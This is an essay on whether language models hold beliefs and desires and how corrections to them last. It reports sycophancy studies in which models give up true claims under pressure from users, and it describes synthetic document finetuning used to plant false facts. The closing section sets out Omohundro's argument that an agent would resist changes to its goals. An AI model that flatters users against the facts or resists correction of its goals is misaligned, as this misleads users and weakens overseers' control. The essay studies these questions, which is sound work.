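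In one experiment, researchers told a language model what probability of heads a source had reported for a coin and how reliable the source had been in the past. They then asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer who answers 60 to the first question answers 0.6 to the second. But when asked about the next hundred tosses, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept to the reported rate even after 16 new observations. When asked about the next toss, it revised the rate, giving the source's report as much weight as 54 observations. With only the first question, the researchers would have concluded that the model was dogmatic about the coin.

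The form of the evidence also affected how much weight the models gave it. Nine models treated 64 tosses as if there had been between 20 and 53 when they saw the tosses written out, and between 9 and 151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. People have a related weakness, since their confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

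Reasoning made a large difference. When allowed to reason first, three of the models wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw the totals or the full record. When a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count. Two leading models of autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave the tosses a weight close to 64 in both forms, but GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55–73% of the weight it gave the full record.

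Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and have to recover it from the text each time. Doyle's truth maintenance system, by contrast, stored its reasons. People often keep a conclusion after forgetting how they reached it, so this alone wouldn't show that a model has no belief. But how firmly the model holds an estimate may depend on what it happens to reread. Coin tosses are also an unusually easy case, because the evidence, unlike most, comes down to two numbers that a model can write out.

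### Madrid, the Moon and two plus two

People hold some beliefs, such as that they have hands, so firmly that almost no argument could change their minds. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for similar beliefs in language models. They chose five claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people have landed on the Moon, that evolution happened, that the earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They challenged these claims in 20-turn conversations with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

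The user's challenges included no evidence against the claims themselves. The user sometimes appealed to friendship or trust between them and the model, and sometimes questioned whether a model can know anything when all its information comes from training. The user also used the model's earlier concessions against it and criticised the way it argued.

All sixteen models gave up at least one true claim under pressure, and the older ones typically did so within three to eight turns. After appeals to friendship, some accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain, and others gave up evolution. Sceptical arguments led some to withdraw even 2 + 2 = 4. Several of the newer models resisted the personal appeals. They pointed out the inconsistency the user was trying to create, rejected the premise behind it, and kept to the facts even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But general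 sceptical arguments still worked on them. A model would grant that its confidence was only a product of its training, apply this to the claim in question, and then withdraw the claim.

G. E. Moore was surer that he had hands than he was of any premise a sceptic might use, so he concluded that one of the sceptic's premises must be false. Sokol and colleagues expected a core belief to be protected in this way. But when the models gave way, they never took the option of keeping the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

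The study shows that somebody can talk these models out of very secure claims, but not how easily. The researchers counted a model as having given way at a turn if it did so in one run out of five, and they counted suspending judgement the same as asserting the falsehood. But a student who leaves a seminar on scepticism saying that perhaps nobody knows whether there is a physical world hasn't come to believe that there isn't one. The researchers also didn't try the conversations on people, or on claims that matter less to everything else a model says, so we can't tell whether it is harder to talk the models out of 2 + 2 = 4 than out of a minor date in history.

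In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give way under more ordinary pressure. They put 200 questions to eight models from 2026 with reasoning switched off. A user then pushed a particular answer three times. By the end, the models had adopted a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles.

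A puzzle counted as hard here if the user's claim was difficult to check. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, ruling this out may take one clue or sixteen together. Models conceded 35.5% of the time on hard puzzles they couldn't solve, and 3.5% on those they could. The researchers retested two of the models with as much reasoning as possible, and the models' concession rates on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repeating the answer.

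Psychologists distinguish between conforming to fit in and conforming because you take others' opinions as evidence. Someone who can't solve a puzzle and accepts a confident friend's answer may be doing the second, which can be sensible. But the friend adds no evidence by repeating the same answer.

### Is sycophancy a kind of updating?

A model that agrees with a user's false claim may only be humouring the user. Polonius does this when he agrees with Hamlet that a cloud looks like a camel, then a weasel, then a whale, so his answers reveal little about what he sees. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models do the same. They told four models from 2026 either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A model that was humouring the user should have stopped when the user couldn't see its answer,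 but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

The models also followed false claims that the researchers attributed to an expert or a reference work, and did so far more often than they followed the user's own opinion. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely a mistake in weighing testimony. The user's opinion is evidence, but the models give it too much weight.

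The audience test alone doesn't establish this, because training might have left the models with a habit of agreeing with users no matter who is reading. But that habit wouldn't explain why a textbook influences the models more than a user does.

If sycophancy is a kind of updating, making a model less sycophantic could make it worse at accepting corrections. There is some evidence of this from a comparison in which half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Credibility raised the rate by 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 points for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 seems to have been less likely to adopt suggestions in general, without being better at telling good sources from bad.

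Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained four small models to resist unsupported objections. In one case, the model gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given evidence. Training for both abilities at once reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A model can therefore score well on resisting pressure just by being less likely to change its answers, even when given evidence that they're wrong.

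When a moral question has no agreed answer, it is hard to say how much a model should resist disagreement. In an experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a model discussed moral questions with three other agents. When all three opposed it, the more capable models conformed in 41.5% of cases and the less capable ones in 91.5%. The second figure looks too high, but three people who disagree with you about a moral question may have seen something you missed.

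### What a changed answer shows

In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) argues that results such as FlipFlop don't show that every changed answer is irrational, or that the models have no beliefs. A model that gives a new answer may have changed its view, worked the answer out again and got a different result, or taken on a different role in the conversation.

Wu makes the point more precise with an account of belief from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On this account, believing something means giving it a probability that stays above a threshold of at least one half under any supposition compatible with all one's beliefs. A high probability alone isn't enough. For example, a woman who holds one of 100 lottery tickets gives a probability of 0.99 to losing, but if she supposes that the winning ticket is either hers or her neighbour's, that probability drops to 0.5. So she doesn't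 believe that she will lose, though she thinks it very likely.

Suppose a model says that the earth is round, a user challenges it, and the model then says that the earth is flat. According to Wu, the second answer can't express a belief if all of the following are true:

- The first answer expressed a belief in Leitgeb's sense.
- The challenge was evidence compatible with everything the model believed.
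- The model revised its probabilities by Bayes's theorem.
- What the model reports as its belief after the challenge is a belief in the same sense.

The last condition is that the second answer expresses a belief, so at least one of the four must be false. The model may never have believed that the earth was round, it may have believed this and reasoned badly, or it may still believe it and be playing along. The experiments don't show which. On Leitgeb's account, a model could also stop believing that the earth is round without believing that it is flat. Sokol and colleagues counted this as giving way.

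Wu is right about single answers, but we can learn more from a long record of answers. If a model agreed with whoever had spoken last, on every subject and however they put it, there would be little point in saying that it had beliefs and kept misreporting them. Researchers could also check, as Sokol and colleagues suggest, whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it gives way. If the old representation remained, the model might be agreeing only outwardly, like Polonius. If it changed too, the model might be more like someone who has been persuaded.

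### Can a believer be too easily persuaded?

Research on sycophancy describes language models that people can talk out of true answers without offering any evidence. Anyone who accepts the argument from error might expect nearly the reverse, that a machine would stick to its answers.

A defender of the argument might base a new objection on this. Helton holds that a state isn't a belief if its holder can't revise it, and perhaps it also isn't one if anyone can dislodge it, because beliefs have to last long enough to be useful. Suppose a man thinks his keys are in the kitchen, but drops the idea whenever someone asks if he is sure and returns to it whenever someone nods. He might never go to the kitchen to look, and we would hesitate to say where he thought his keys were.

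Gullible people still have beliefs. A state can pass Helton's test even if it responds to pressure as well as to evidence. It would fail if it changed just as readily without evidence as with it, because then its changes wouldn't be responses to evidence. A state that never changed, whatever the evidence, would fail for the same reason.

The tested models aren't that indiscriminate. Gemma 3 overreacted to all the advisers, but it gave way more readily to one with a better record. The words "70% accuracy" were all the information it had about the adviser, and a person in the same position would have had nothing else to go on. This weakens the defender's possible objection that the model was responding only to those words.

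Llama-3.1-8B's view of the coin is a harder case, because new tosses changed its answer to one of the researchers' questions but not to an equivalent one. Perhaps the model had a separate estimate for each question and could revise only one of them. Or perhaps it had no standing estimate and produced one only when asked.

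## Does a correction last, and what holds the belief?

A user asks a chat assistant when the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, and it answers December 1878. She pastes in a December 1879 newspaper report that the bridge has just collapsed. The assistant agrees that it was wrong, adds that the bridge opened in 1878, and uses the right date for the rest of the conversation. The next morning she asks the same question in a new session and gets 1878 again.

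In the first session, the model seemed to change its answer for a good reason. If a person accepted a correction on Monday and repeated the error on Tuesday, we would think he had forgotten or had agreed only out of politeness. To interpret the model's behavior, we need to know what happened to the correction and what could have held the belief in the first place.

### Where a correction can go

In the first session, the correction was only in the context, where the user had pasted the report, and it could affect the model's answers only while it stayed there. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a standard model begins every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones.

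The program around the model could also save a note, such as "The Tay Bridge fell in December 1879", and copy it into the context of later sessions. The user might write the note, or the model might produce an instruction to save it. The program could similarly search a collection of documents, usually maintained by someone else, before the model answers. A note or document helps only if the program finds it when it is needed.

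The remaining place to make the correction is in the weights. The user can't change them by talking to the model, but the developer can, either by training the model on text that gives the right date or by *model editing*, which adjusts the weights to change a particular answer. Such a change affects every later session with every user, but the developer may never hear about the newspaper report.

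### Shanahan on evidence from the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Without this ability, he thought, a system can't really distinguish truth from falsehood.

His requirement is weaker than Helton's in one respect. She holds that a believer must be able to revise each of its beliefs, whereas he says his point doesn't concern any specific belief. On his account, Sheryl could have a false belief about market day because the rest of her mind still responds to evidence.

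Shanahan denied that a language model by itself can update beliefs. It produces "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon, and "the Shire" when asked where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. Although the first answer is about the world and the second is about a novel, in both cases the model only predicts which words are likely to come next. It has nothing outside its text to check either answer against. On this view, a model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

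He thought it made more sense to ask whether a larger system that includes the model has beliefs. He denied that a simple question-answering program does. But he imagined a system that regularly consulted a reliable website and edited the model's weights to keep its answers accurate. He found it more tempting to ascribe beliefs to that system, but warned that it would still be very different from a person, who learns language by sharing a world with other speakers. He did not claim that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs.

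Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan infers how a model works from what training rewards it for. Keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text, as it should when the text is a record of a chess game. This is a good answer to the claim that a model *only* predicts words, but it doesn't show that the model can update.

The newspaper report is a better reply. It was evidence from the world, although it reached the model as text, and the model changed its answer because of it. Most people who know when the Tay Bridge fell have only read about it too. The weights alone don't meet Shanahan's requirement, because they don't change while the model is in use, but the model together with its context seems to meet it at least partly while the session lasts.

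### Which of them believed it?

How we describe what happened to the user depends on what we take the believer to be. If it is the model, and the model is just its weights, its belief never changed, and it only said it agreed on the first day. If the believer is the session, meaning the weights together with a particular context, it did correct its belief. The session on the second day is a different believer that has never seen the report, so it isn't reversing a correction it had accepted. If the believer is the whole system, including any saved notes, it learned the right date and then lost it because it didn't save the correction.

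The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has suggested that a model trained on many people's writing has no beliefs of its own, and that beliefs belong only to the people or characters it represents in a given context. A helpful assistant and a boastful Victorian engineer in a story might then believe different things about the bridge, though the same weights produce both characters' words.

Cases of amnesia count against one version of the argument from error, which says that a system that can't keep a correction never really made one. Henry Molaison, long known to psychologists only as H.M., lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He could follow a conversation but soon forgot that it had taken place. A doctor who corrected him about a date might have had to do it again an hour later. Nobody concluded from this that he had no beliefs or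 that he only pretended to accept corrections.

People with poor memories can also write things down. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, finds 53rd Street, and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. On their view, some of his beliefs are stored outside his head.

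If Clark and Chalmers are right, a system that saves a note about the Tay Bridge might believe that the bridge fell in 1879, even though its weights still favour 1878. But they counted what was in Otto's notebook as belief only because he always has it with him and trusts it without hesitation. A program may fail to find its note and repeat the old error. Otto's case would be closer to the model's if he still had a vivid, false memory of the museum being on 35th Street and went there whenever he forgot to check his notebook. We would probably say that he had two conflicting beliefs, or that his belief depended on whether his notebook was open.

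### Changing one answer in the weights

Changing the weights should avoid this conflict, but it creates others. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested early editing methods on models with about 100 million weights, tiny by today's standards. Before any editing, the models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question only 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. A model that says a viper has no brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, but the models followed this kind of reasoning only 16.5% of the time.

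Ordinary training on one question changed the answer as intended at least 98% of the time, and editing could make the answers to different wordings of that question much more consistent. But changing what a model said about the awards that the chemist Mary Good had won might also change its answer about where she had studied. On the dataset with this example, more than half of such unrelated answers about the same person changed after one edit, and more than 90% after ten edits in a row.

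Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether they could replace a model's answer with another that it already rated as plausible. Hase and colleagues found that replacing a wrong answer with the right one was slightly harder. In one comparison, these corrections succeeded 94.5% of the time, versus 97.4% for the earlier kind of replacement.

### What else should change?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often can't say what a successful edit would look like. If we edit a model so that it no longer answers that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street, it's unclear what address it should give instead. If we edited it to answer that the moon is made of cheese, nobody could list everything else that would have to change. An edit also usually comes without a source. The user with the newspaper gave the model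 a reason to change its answer, whereas an edit supplies only a question and the desired answer.

Queen Victoria crossed the Tay Bridge in June 1879, which she could not have done if it had collapsed in 1878. A model that has properly taken in the corrected date of the disaster should treat her crossing as consistent with it. It is less clear whether the model should also lose some trust in the source of the wrong date.

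To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world in which they knew how the facts were related. They took people and their properties from Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others, so that where people had studied affected what jobs they were likely to have. They trained a small model from scratch on sentences about this world, then compared its response to each edit with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The reasoner works out the probability of a job by adding up, over all the schools a person might have attended,

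P(job given school) × P(school).

Suppose that 60% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 5% of everyone else. If new evidence raises the probability that a woman studied there from 0.02 to 0.95, the probability that she is a politician should rise from about 0.06 to about 0.57.

The edited model reliably named the new school. But when that change would have led the ideal reasoner to change its answer about a fact such as the person's job, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. It could even accept a sentence without accepting the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. The researchers caution that a larger model might do better.

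### How deeply can training plant a fact?

Training on many documents seems to work better than editing a single answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of giving a much larger model false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They stated the fact as persuasively as they could in the prompt, edited the weights directly, and used *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training the model on invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts that take the fact for granted. For this training, they used 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages.

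Direct editing worked badly. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use the false facts in tasks that depended on them indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against a false fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on documents mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Reasoning for longer made little difference.

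A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tries to combine the two approaches by training a model to treat facts listed in its prompt as if it had learned them from documents. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the facts still held up less well when challenged than facts trained into the weights.

The prompted models were right to give up these claims, because they were false. But a note that corrects a real error also contradicts what the weights encode, so a model may give it up too. If another user later insists that the Tay Bridge fell in 1878, the model may follow the user and ignore the note, in which case it is relying on the note less than Otto relied on his notebook.

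Training on documents has limits too. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on texts in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by eight instead of four. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated it. In a smaller model, a strict probe of its internal states distinguished most of the planted falsehoods from what the model had learned in the usual way, and missed only highly plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events. The researchers add that a model might represent a fact differently without disbelieving it.

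They treat resistance to challenge as a sign of belief, whereas Shanahan and Helton look for the ability to change. These tests can conflict, because a claim that no evidence could shift would do very well on the first and fail Helton's. But the experiment probably doesn't show that the model was unable to revise its view about cakes. It had been trained on 40,000 documents that supported baking them at 450°F, and its opponent offered arguments in a conversation. A person who had read only recipes giving that temperature might reasonably hold out too.

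### Models that keep learning

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the model should learn. A model that kept learning during use might store a user's correction in its weights without anyone's help. Researchers call this *continual learning*, and work on it in 2026 covers memory outside the model and changes within the model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites studies of systems that manage their own saved notes and models that learn to modify themselves.

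Neither approach seems best for everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on tasks that arrive one after another, including some in which facts have changed since the model's original training. Methods that change only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for learning changed facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A system that learned this way from users' approval might store 1879 after one conversation and 1878 after another.

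Developers also have a practical reason to keep the weights fixed. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models is the loss of certification, not the computing time. People test a model before and after release, look for dangerous behaviour and sometimes formally approve it. Their reports cover only the weights they tested, so if the weights change, the reports no longer describe the model in use. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights while the released file stays the same, though it leaves one step of its argument open.

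So a chat assistant forgets its corrections partly because a company has chosen to run the model that way, for safety and convenience. The forgetting is more a result of that choice than evidence of what a machine could do.

### Revision or only alteration?

Suppose the developer retrains the model and every new session now gives 1879. This counts as revision only if the model changed because of a reason against the old date. If an engineer edited the answer, the reason was in the engineer's mind, and the same method would have put in 1897 just as easily. Like fixing Davidson's bathtub, that edit would be alteration even if the new date were correct.

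Training on documents is a harder case. If the documents include newspaper reports from December 1879, then evidence against the old date caused the change. It doesn't seem to matter that somebody else chose the documents, since pupils can change their minds because of what a teacher gives them to read. It wouldn't matter if the documents were invented either, since a historian who gives up a true belief because of a forgery has still revised it for a reason, though a misleading one.

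The objection is that training might push the weights towards whatever the text contains, whether or not it is good evidence. Hase and colleagues suggest that models may never have learned to revise their beliefs. The text they learn from doesn't change as the world does, and nothing in ordinary training requires them to reconcile new information with what they have already learned. A few more steps of the same training may therefore bear little resemblance to belief revision.

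But training shows some signs of being selective. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models sometimes learn more from text that resembles earlier reliable text than from text that resembles unreliable text. In the experiments on planted facts, the same kind of training had a weaker effect when a fact contradicted basic science. What a model has already learned seems to influence how fully it accepts something new, as a person's background beliefs do. So training on documents is probably somewhere between an engineer's edit and a person's reading, and it is closer to reading when the model's response depends on how good the evidence is.

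Shanahan's move from the model to the larger system helps a defender of machine belief only if the added parts don't include a person who does all the revising. A defender could count the developers as part of the system and then say that the system notices and corrects its errors. But that standard is too easy to meet, because even a printed timetable would meet it if we counted the clerk who reprints it.

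### Four standards for a belief

We can also ask what would show that the model had a belief to correct. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a way the model might mark sentences as true or false and use those marks in producing its output. They propose four standards, which a model can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers, because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. Accuracy is not enough by itself, since a probe may pick up something that merely goes along with truth in the examples. Researchers had found a probe that was right more than 80% of the time on simple statements, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

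*Coherence* requires the marks to obey norms like those Hofweber and colleagues discussed, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. But marks that track what most people in the West believe could also be fairly coherent, so coherent marks don't necessarily represent truth.

*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth the same way whatever the subject, so that a method of reading its beliefs about cities also works for numbers or bridges. There is some evidence that models don't fully meet this standard. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern distinguishing true from false statements could differ even between closely related kinds of statement.

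*Use* requires the marks to affect what the model does in the way beliefs should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to somebody going out in the rain. If researchers change its internal mark for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the mark functioned as a belief.

Uniformity seems the least secure of these standards. Nobody knows whether human brains represent truth in a single way, yet we still think other people have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this standard is practical. They think it would not be useful to speak of a model's beliefs if those were scattered in ways that no method could read. That is a reason for researchers to want uniformity, but it hardly shows that a system without it has no beliefs.

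None of the four standards requires a correction to last. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we expect people's beliefs to stay fairly stable from day to day and to change in reasonable ways, but they doubt that belief requires this. They leave the question open for models until researchers can better compare beliefs over time. A model could therefore meet all four standards on both days and still give the user the wrong date on the second.

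### Predicting answers from a single belief

Another approach is to test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behaviour, without looking inside it, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on three tasks, with 500 cases for each task. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

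For each case, the researchers asked a model 16 separate questions. Some were about how likely the event was, and others called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. If the model has a belief about the patient, one number between 0 and 1 should be enough to predict all its answers. So they inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

Several of the questions were the same problem in different words. One version told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another offered a bet that would win two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. With a probability of *p*, the bet is worth taking when

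2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0,

which is also when *p* is above one third. A third version said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, which leads to the same threshold.

For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, while guessing would get 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. They often acted only at a higher probability when the question described a bet, a difference that had largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, a single stated probability also predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together. These results are good evidence that such models don't produce an unrelated answer to every new wording.

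Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the models have beliefs. The sceptic might point to a medical calculator that works out a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then applies whatever threshold the doctor enters. That one number would predict all its decisions perfectly. The models' performance is more impressive because they understand questions in ordinary language on quite different subjects, and because the method could often predict answers to kinds of question it had not been fitted to. But the main test doesn't show whether a model would change its number for good reasons, which is what Shanahan wanted to know.

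The study also compares two of the candidate believers, the weights and the session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, without stating a probability, and then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had in its context, so sessions with the same weights could reach different views of the same patient. But answers from one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions from another, which suggests that the weights gave the sessions a good deal in common.

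So we probably don't have to choose one believer for every purpose. To predict a new session's answers about the Tay Bridge, we need to know what the weights encode and whether the program will find a saved note. To predict how the first session would have answered more of the user's questions about Queen Victoria's journey, we also need to know that she had pasted in the newspaper report.

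## Can a desire be wrong, and could a machine correct its own?

The chat assistant that dated the Tay Bridge disaster to 1878 was wrong because the bridge fell in 1879. It is harder to say what could make a desire wrong, since a desire, unlike a belief, is not supposed to match how the world already is. Yet people say they want the wrong things, and sometimes they stop wanting them.

### Hume's fruit

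The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reasoning can tell us what is true and what causes what, but can't by itself make us want anything. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume also thought that a desire can't be false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. He said that his being angry no more refers to something else than his being over five feet tall does.

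Hume allowed that we may call a desire unreasonable if it depends on something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't get us what we want. If you long for a fruit because you think it is delicious, your longing stops when someone convinces you that it isn't. Even then, he said, the mistake is strictly in the belief. If a man has no false beliefs, nothing he wants is contrary to reason, even if he would rather let the whole world end than have his finger scratched.

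### A craving for a cigarette

Suppose Nora has smoked for ten years and craves a cigarette after dinner. She wants to go to the kitchen because she thinks there is a packet there, and she loses that desire when she remembers she finished it. She may also smoke partly because she thinks it keeps her colds away, until a doctor tells her otherwise. Hume's account covers both changes. But she may know all the facts about smoking and still have the craving. Hume would say the craving isn't unreasonable, because he said people can prefer what they admit is worse for them without being unreasonable.

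Nora might well disagree, because she wishes she didn't have the craving. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that an unwilling addict like Nora acts on a desire she doesn't want to act on, and can't help doing so. Another smoker might have the same craving and never ask whether he wants it. Frankfurt called such a person a *wanton*. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

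On this view, Nora's craving is wrong by a standard she applies to herself, even though none of her beliefs is false. But it's not obvious why the second-order desire should be the standard. A boy might enjoy his piano lessons but wish he didn't, because his friends laugh at him. Like Nora, he has a desire he would rather not have, but in his case we might think his wish not to enjoy the lessons is the mistake.

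The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't depend on second-order desires. Loeb (1995) reports that Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". In this process, which Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*, nobody tells the person what is good. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that she draws on accepted science, public evidence and logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect the desire.

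This goes further than Hume, because a fact may have little effect on someone who already believes it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far off to worry about. Picturing that future vividly might remove a desire that knowing about it did not.

If Nora's craving would fade in this way, it is irrational by Brandt's test. But if she is so addicted to nicotine that the craving would persist, it counts as rational, which seems wrong.

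Peter Railton's version avoids this result. As Zhuang (2025) summarises it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully rational and informed version of her would want her actual self to want it. The informed Nora might crave cigarettes as much as ever and still want the actual Nora to be free of the craving.

Her advice depends on what she still cares about, such as seeing her daughter grow up. A smoker whose informed self cared only about the next few months might get different advice. Zhuang doubts that the account can do everything Railton wanted, including making a person's good a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

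### Wanting what is not good

On a much older view, known as the *guise of the good*, to desire something is to see it as good in some way. Anscombe imagined a person who says they want a saucer of mud. If the person couldn't say what would be good about having one, we would have trouble understanding them.

On this view, a desire can be mistaken much as a belief can. Nora's craving is wrong if it presents smoking as better than it is, whatever she or an informed version of her would say. She may be unable to stop the cigarette from seeming good even after deciding that it isn't, just as a shaded disc still looks like a bump to someone who knows the page is flat.

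The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, even if he sees nothing good about doing so. If a desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, this man desires to turn on radios. Defenders of the guise of the good can reply that he has only an urge. But for a desire to be wrong on their view, there must also be facts about what is good. Hume would deny that reasoning alone could discover such facts and make us want anything.

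### What a chess program can give up

Suppose a chess program moves its queen towards an undefended pawn because it calculates that capturing the pawn will put it slightly ahead. A move later, it searches further and finds that its opponent could trap the queen after the capture, so it moves the queen back. Hume's account fits this well, because the program was pursuing the pawn as a means to winning and dropped that subgoal when it corrected its misjudgment of the position.

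The program rates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, so it has no way to judge whether winning is a bad goal. Frankfurt would call it a wanton, if he granted that it had desires. It would also pass Brandt's test, because if it knew everything about chess it would play perfectly and still try to win. But passing means little, since no fact could have made it fail. On the guise of the good, we would need a reason to think that the program sees winning as good. A high score in its memory doesn't give us one, because it shows only which moves the program will choose.

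Davidson denied that a chess computer wants to win, partly because it has no other desires that could compete with winning. For the same reason, it can't object to winning. Nora can object to her craving because she also wants to be healthy and to see her daughter grow up.

### Four squares or five

A goal can also be about something that turns out not to exist. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid called *caloric*. A man of that time might have said he wanted more caloric in his study. There is no such fluid, so by Hume's rule his desire was unreasonable. But people still wanted warm rooms after scientists gave up the theory.

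A program may have only the definition of its goal to go by. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum picture of the world, in which atoms aren't fundamental or clearly defined and may not appear at all. It can no longer tell which states of the world would satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, because an agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains.

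He suggests translating the goal into the new model, and tests the idea on a simple case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's program looks for the translation that allows each model to predict as accurately as possible what would happen in the other, including what the agent would see. It gives these results:

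| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The value of a new square is the average value of the old squares it corresponds to, weighted by these probabilities. The old goal gave the fourth square a value of 1 and the others 0, so the fifth square now gets 1 and the rest get 0. The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the new second square would get a value of 1 and the third 0.503. The agent would then treat standing in the middle as about half a success, and it's hard to say whether that would be right.

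De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. But the agent might then manipulate those inputs instead of changing the world as its makers wanted.

Evidence leads the agent in the corridor to change how it represents its goal, but that evidence doesn't count against wanting to stand at the right end. The translation is meant to preserve the old goal as far as possible. The agent has no view about whether the translation is good, and de Blanc judges that by his own intuition. He points out that people face such crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret what they value.

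### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a sufficiently capable agent will usually try to keep its goals. He assumes that the agent has a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and that it chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. The agent would judge changing its utility function like any other action, by the function it has now.

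Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of someone trying to make a chess robot value checkers as well. Suppose the robot expects to win 900 games of chess a year as it is, or 450 games each of chess and checkers if it is changed. After the change it would value all 900 wins, but at present it values only the 450 at chess, so it would resist the change.

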